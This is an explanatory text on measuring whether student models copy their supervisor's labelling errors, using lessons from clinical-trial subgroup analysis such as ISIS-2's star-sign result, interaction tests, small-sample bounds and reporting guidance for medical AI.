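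Later outcomes don't depend on how anyone read the original scan, but the supervisor's decisions can affect which outcomes anyone records. Suppose 100 patients have cancer, and a doctor sends 75 for a biopsy and the other 25 home. If the researchers count only cancers confirmed by biopsy, the doctor will seem to have found every case. So would a student model that learned to overlook the same 25 patients. Following up a random sample of the patients sent home would expose the problem. Treatment can also distort outcomes, because a patient treated in time may never develop the illness that a model correctly predicted.

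A more accurate test can still miss the same cases as the test it checks. If two DNA tests target the same stretch of a bacterium's DNA, both will miss a strain that lacks it. Statistical methods can estimate the accuracy of several imperfect tests without a perfect one, but many assume that the tests make mistakes independently, an assumption Hawkins and colleagues call "highly questionable" in most cases. More flexible models allow for related mistakes, but the FDA warns that different models can fit the same data equally well and give very different estimates of accuracy. It recommends reporting the results under several sets of assumptions. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* notes that discrepant analysis often uses an imperfect third test, which adds another possible source of shared mistakes.

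For some tasks, a program can work out the answer, for example by adding two numbers or running another program to check its output. This avoids relying on human judgement for each case, but a person still has to choose the rule. Suppose the supervisor and the person who writes the reference program both believe that every fourth year is a leap year. The program will then treat 1900 as a leap year and mark a student wrong for correctly saying that it wasn't. A second program might reveal the mistake, but only if its author works out the rule from a different source.

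## Subgroup analysis in clinical trials and the limits of small strata

Scoring each stratum separately can expose copied errors, but it also turns up chance differences, especially when the strata are small. Medical researchers have faced this problem in clinical trials for decades. Their best-known warning comes from ISIS-2, a trial of heart-attack treatments.

### Aspirin and star signs

*Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) reported on a trial of aspirin and streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots, in 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. About half the patients, chosen at random, took aspirin for a month, and the rest took a placebo. Within five weeks, 9.4% of the aspirin group had died of vascular causes, compared with 11.8% of the placebo group. The researchers also analysed the effect of aspirin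 separately by patients' star signs.

| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo | Change in odds of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 150 | 147 | +9% |
| All others | 654 | 869 | −28% |
| All patients | 804 | 1,016 | −23% |

(The death counts for the star signs come from EBCTCG's *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*, a table by a group that pools breast cancer trials. It misprints 654 as 564.)

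In the ISIS-2 trial, aspirin appeared useless for people born under Gemini or Libra. The ISIS-2 group published this result as a warning about subgroup analysis, and argued that the overall effect is the best estimate for every star sign. Aspirin also seemed not to prevent deaths in patients with diabetes or in those who had already had a heart attack, and these results were about as striking as the astrological one. But aspirin clearly prevented further heart attacks in patients who had already had one (38 among 1,454 patients given aspirin, against 66 among 1,483 not given it), so the researchers found it implausible that it had no effect on deaths in that group.

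The EBCTCG gives a similar example from ISIS-1, an earlier trial of the heart drug atenolol. The reduction in deaths on the day of treatment or the next day was statistically significant for only one star sign, Leo. When the researchers counted deaths over the first week instead, it was significant only for Scorpio.

### What trial researchers do about it

One precaution is to choose the subgroups before seeing the results. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guide to reporting randomised trials, treats planned analyses as much more reliable than those suggested by the data. It cites a survey of surgical trials in which 91% of subgroup analyses were unplanned. According to *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews*, researchers should ideally also predict the direction of the difference.

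For a student model, this means listing the supervisor's likely systematic errors before scoring the student. A tester who knows that the supervisor is a keyword rule could predict that both it and its student will misread sarcasm. If the tester notices the problem with sarcasm only while reading the student's mistakes, the pattern is a hypothesis to test on new reviews.

Researchers also need to test the difference between subgroups, not just each subgroup alone. In a hypothetical trial from the EBCTCG, 18 of 500 treated patients born on even dates die, compared with 22 of 500 untreated ones. For odd dates, the figures are 22 and 38. Only the odd-date result is statistically significant, so separate tests would suggest that the treatment works only for people born on odd dates. Yet chance alone would produce a difference between the subgroups at least this extreme about one time in eight.

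An interaction test assesses whether chance could explain the difference between the treatment effects in two subgroups. *Subgroup Analysis of Trials Is Rarely Easy (SATIRE)* explains that testing each subgroup separately does not address this question. Many trials have relied on separate tests anyway. *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power* cites reviews in which the share of trials using a formal interaction test ranged from 6% to 43%.

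A tester can apply this test to a student model by treating the supervisor's labels and the true labels as two treatments, with a repeated mistake as the outcome. In the invented film-review example, Student A repeated all 100 of the supervisor's mistakes on sarcastic reviews, and the model trained on true labels repeated 22, a difference of 78 percentage points. On the 200 scattered mistakes, Student A repeated 20 and the other model repeated 18, a difference of one point. The interaction is the gap between these differences, 77 points, which is far too large to be explained by the choice of test cases.

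An interaction test alone would not have dismissed the star-sign result. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.002 for the difference between Gemini or Libra and the other signs. But the researchers picked out those two signs because their results were unusual, and there are 66 ways to choose two signs from twelve. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of possible comparisons, which raises it to about 0.13, no longer significant. *Interaction analysis of subgroup effects in randomized trials* recommends limiting subgroups to those with strong reasons behind them and adjusting for multiple tests.

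Most trials are too small to detect differences between subgroups. If a trial has two equal subgroups, the estimated effect in each has twice the variance of the overall estimate. The difference between them has four times the variance, or twice the standard error. Detecting a subgroup difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many patients as detecting the overall effect. A difference twice as large takes no extra patients, a rule of thumb that appears in *Design considerations in a clinical trial of a cognitive behavioural intervention*. In a breast cancer example from *Challenges and Solutions to Pre- and Post-Randomization Subgroup Analyses*, a trial that needs 240 patients to detect an overall effect would need 898 to detect that the treatment works only on high-grade tumours.

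A treatment may help a subgroup even when the trial shows no significant benefit there, because the subgroup analysis has low power. An earlier trial, GISSI, found no significant effect of streptokinase in patients with a previous heart attack, but ISIS-2 found a clear effect in such patients.

Student models have the same problem when the difference is modest. If a student corrects 50% of the supervisor's errors in one stratum and 60% elsewhere, a tester would need about 385 supervisor errors from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A complete failure is much easier to detect. If a student corrects 18 of 20 scattered errors but none of 10 errors on sarcastic reviews, a split that uneven would occur by chance about twice in a million times.

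The lesson of ISIS-2 applies only partly to student models. The researchers expected a treatment that helps patients overall to help most kinds of patient, even if the size of the benefit varies. That expectation is reasonable for aspirin but much less so for a student model, which may be better than its supervisor on average but worse on one group, as in some of the distillation experiments.

### When the student corrects none of the errors

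If a student corrects none of the supervisor's errors in a stratum, the tester may be tempted to conclude that its correction rate there is zero. A small sample can't establish this. If the true correction rate is c, the chance of seeing no corrections among n independent errors is (1 − c)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of c that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Errors tested, none corrected | Upper bound on correction rate |
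|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For all but the smallest samples, 3/n is a good approximation.

Whether ten cases are enough depends on what the tester wants to know. If a model trained on true labels corrects 78% of errors of the same kind, an upper bound of 26% on the student's rate shows a large gap. If that model corrects only 20%, the student might do just as well, so the result is not evidence of copying.

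The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Suppose a medical test set has 100 wrongly labelled X-rays from only ten patients, and the student gives the same answer for every X-ray of a given patient. The tester then has only ten independent results, and the upper bound rises from 3% to 26%. Paraphrases of one film review cause the same problem. The bound also applies only to the student tested, because another training run could produce a student with a different correction rate.

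### Finding enough cases

A tester who labels cases at random needs to label 1,000 on average to find 100 from a stratum that makes up a tenth of the data, and 10,000 if the stratum makes up a hundredth. The number found varies by chance, so the tester should plan to label more.

| | Stratum is 10% of data | Stratum is 1% of data |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for 100 cases, on average | 1,000 | 10,000 |
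| Labels for a 95% chance of 100 cases | 1,160 | 11,700 |
| Labels for a 95% chance of 100 supervisor errors, if the supervisor errs on 30% of the stratum | 3,900 | 39,000 |

Only the last row matters for a correction rate. The supervisor misread all the sarcastic reviews, so the second and third rows would be the same for them.

A tester can avoid most of this work if readily available information identifies the stratum, such as the scanner type recorded with each X-ray. The tester can then draw 100 cases directly from that stratum. Because this changes the sample's proportions, the tester must weight each stratum by its real share of the data when calculating overall accuracy. This shortcut doesn't help with a hidden stratum. A program that flags likely sarcastic reviews could speed up the search, but it would probably find the obvious examples first, and the student may do better on those.

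### Why the worst stratum looks worse than it is

Suppose a student is 87% accurate on each of 20 strata, and the tester has 50 cases from each. By chance, the worst-scoring stratum will appear only about 77.5% accurate on average, nearly ten points too low. With 500 cases from each, it would appear about 84% accurate. Measured worst-group accuracy is therefore biased downwards, and the bias is larger when there are more strata or fewer cases in each.

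For a stratum the tester chose in advance, 12 or more errors in 50 cases are significant evidence that accuracy is below 87% (one-sided test, 5% level). But with 20 strata of that size, there is a 39% chance that at least one will have 12 or more errors even if accuracy is 87% in all of them. The Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level for each stratum to 0.25%, which raises the threshold to 15 errors.

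The correction makes real weaknesses harder to detect. If the student's true accuracy in one stratum is only 70%, the chance of detecting this falls from 86% with the 12-error limit to 55% with the 15-error limit. For an audit of copied errors, missing a real weakness may be worse than investigating a false one.

A tester can use the looser of the two limits to shortlist strata, then test those strata on new cases. The new scores don't have the same bias, because chance in the first sample can't affect them. This is particularly useful after an automatic search for failing groups, which may consider far more than 20 groups.

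### Errors in the reference labels

Even a large stratum can give the wrong answer if the reference labels are imperfect. Suppose a supervisor errs on 100 of 1,000 cases with two possible answers, and the reference is independently wrong 2% of the time. The reference will be wrong on about 18 of the 900 cases the supervisor got right, so those will look like supervisor errors. It will also be wrong on about two of the supervisor's 100 errors, and those will go undetected because, with only two possible answers, the reference will match the supervisor.

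apparent supervisor errors = 98 + 18 = 116

The supervisor was right in about 18 of these 116 cases, or 16%. A student that answered all 1,000 cases correctly would seem to correct only 98 of the 116, a correction rate of 84%, and to copy the supervisor's errors in the other 18.

The problem is worse when the supervisor is more accurate. If the supervisor errs on only 20 of 1,000 cases, the tester will see about 39 apparent errors, and half of them will be mistakes in the reference. A perfect student would then have an apparent correction rate of 50%.

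If these two sets of 1,000 cases were strata in the same test, the student would seem to correct errors much less often in the second, even though it corrects every error in both. An interaction test would not show that this difference is false, and more data would only make it more statistically significant.

An accurate second review of the apparent supervisor errors would correct most of the misclassified cases. In the first example, the reviewer would check 116 cases instead of 1,000 and remove the 18 false errors, but would miss the two hidden ones.

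### What current guidance asks of medical AI studies

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) sets out a checklist for researchers reporting the accuracy of AI diagnostic tests. More than 240 people took part in agreeing on its contents. The checklist adds or changes 18 items from the 2015 version for diagnostic tests in general, including items on the dataset and on bias and fairness.

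*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* includes several items relevant to small strata. Researchers should report how they chose the sample size, give accuracy estimates with a measure of precision such as 95% confidence intervals, and separate planned analyses of variation in accuracy from exploratory ones. They should also describe analyses of the model's errors or of bias "if undertaken", so a study can follow the checklist without doing a subgroup analysis. In the copy that one research team filled in, the entries for sample size and for error and bias analysis are blank.

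Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, replaced the 2015 checklist with a 27-item one for models that predict a diagnosis or a future outcome. Researchers using it should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and describe anything they did to make the model fair. Studies don't always follow this guidance. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* reviewed nine studies of models that read breast cancer pathology reports. Only one fully reported its approach to fairness, and six reported nothing about it.

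The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) warns that good results in some subgroups can mask poor ones in others. It recommends that developers plan subgroup analyses by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, hospital and equipment. It also recommends deciding beforehand how to handle multiple comparisons and using confidence intervals that account for repeated measurements from the same patient.

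The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed finishing this guidance as a second-tier priority. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it had become a top priority for fiscal 2027.

Under the draft, a subgroup has to be large enough for a proper statistical test only if the developer makes a specific claim about it. Otherwise, the FDA asks for "reasonable numbers" of patients for meaningful results. This compromise is practical because requiring high power for every subgroup would make many studies unaffordable. However, it allows very weak evidence. If a device detects the disease in all ten affected patients in a subgroup, its true sensitivity there could still be as low as 74%, by the same calculation that gave the 26% bound.

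The draft also warns about software that rejects poor-quality images before making a diagnosis. Some of those images may be difficult cases, so leaving them out can make a device look more accurate than it is. The FDA suggests checking how the results would change if the device had failed on every rejected image. If a device is right on 95% of 900 accepted images but rejects another 100, its accuracy in this worst case is 85.5%.

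STARD-AI has no item for splitting results by whether the source of the training labels was right. But the FDA's draft calls for testing a diagnostic device and a comparator, such as a clinician, on the same patients. If that clinician also labelled the training data, the developer can calculate retention and correction rates for each subgroup from these results without collecting more labels.
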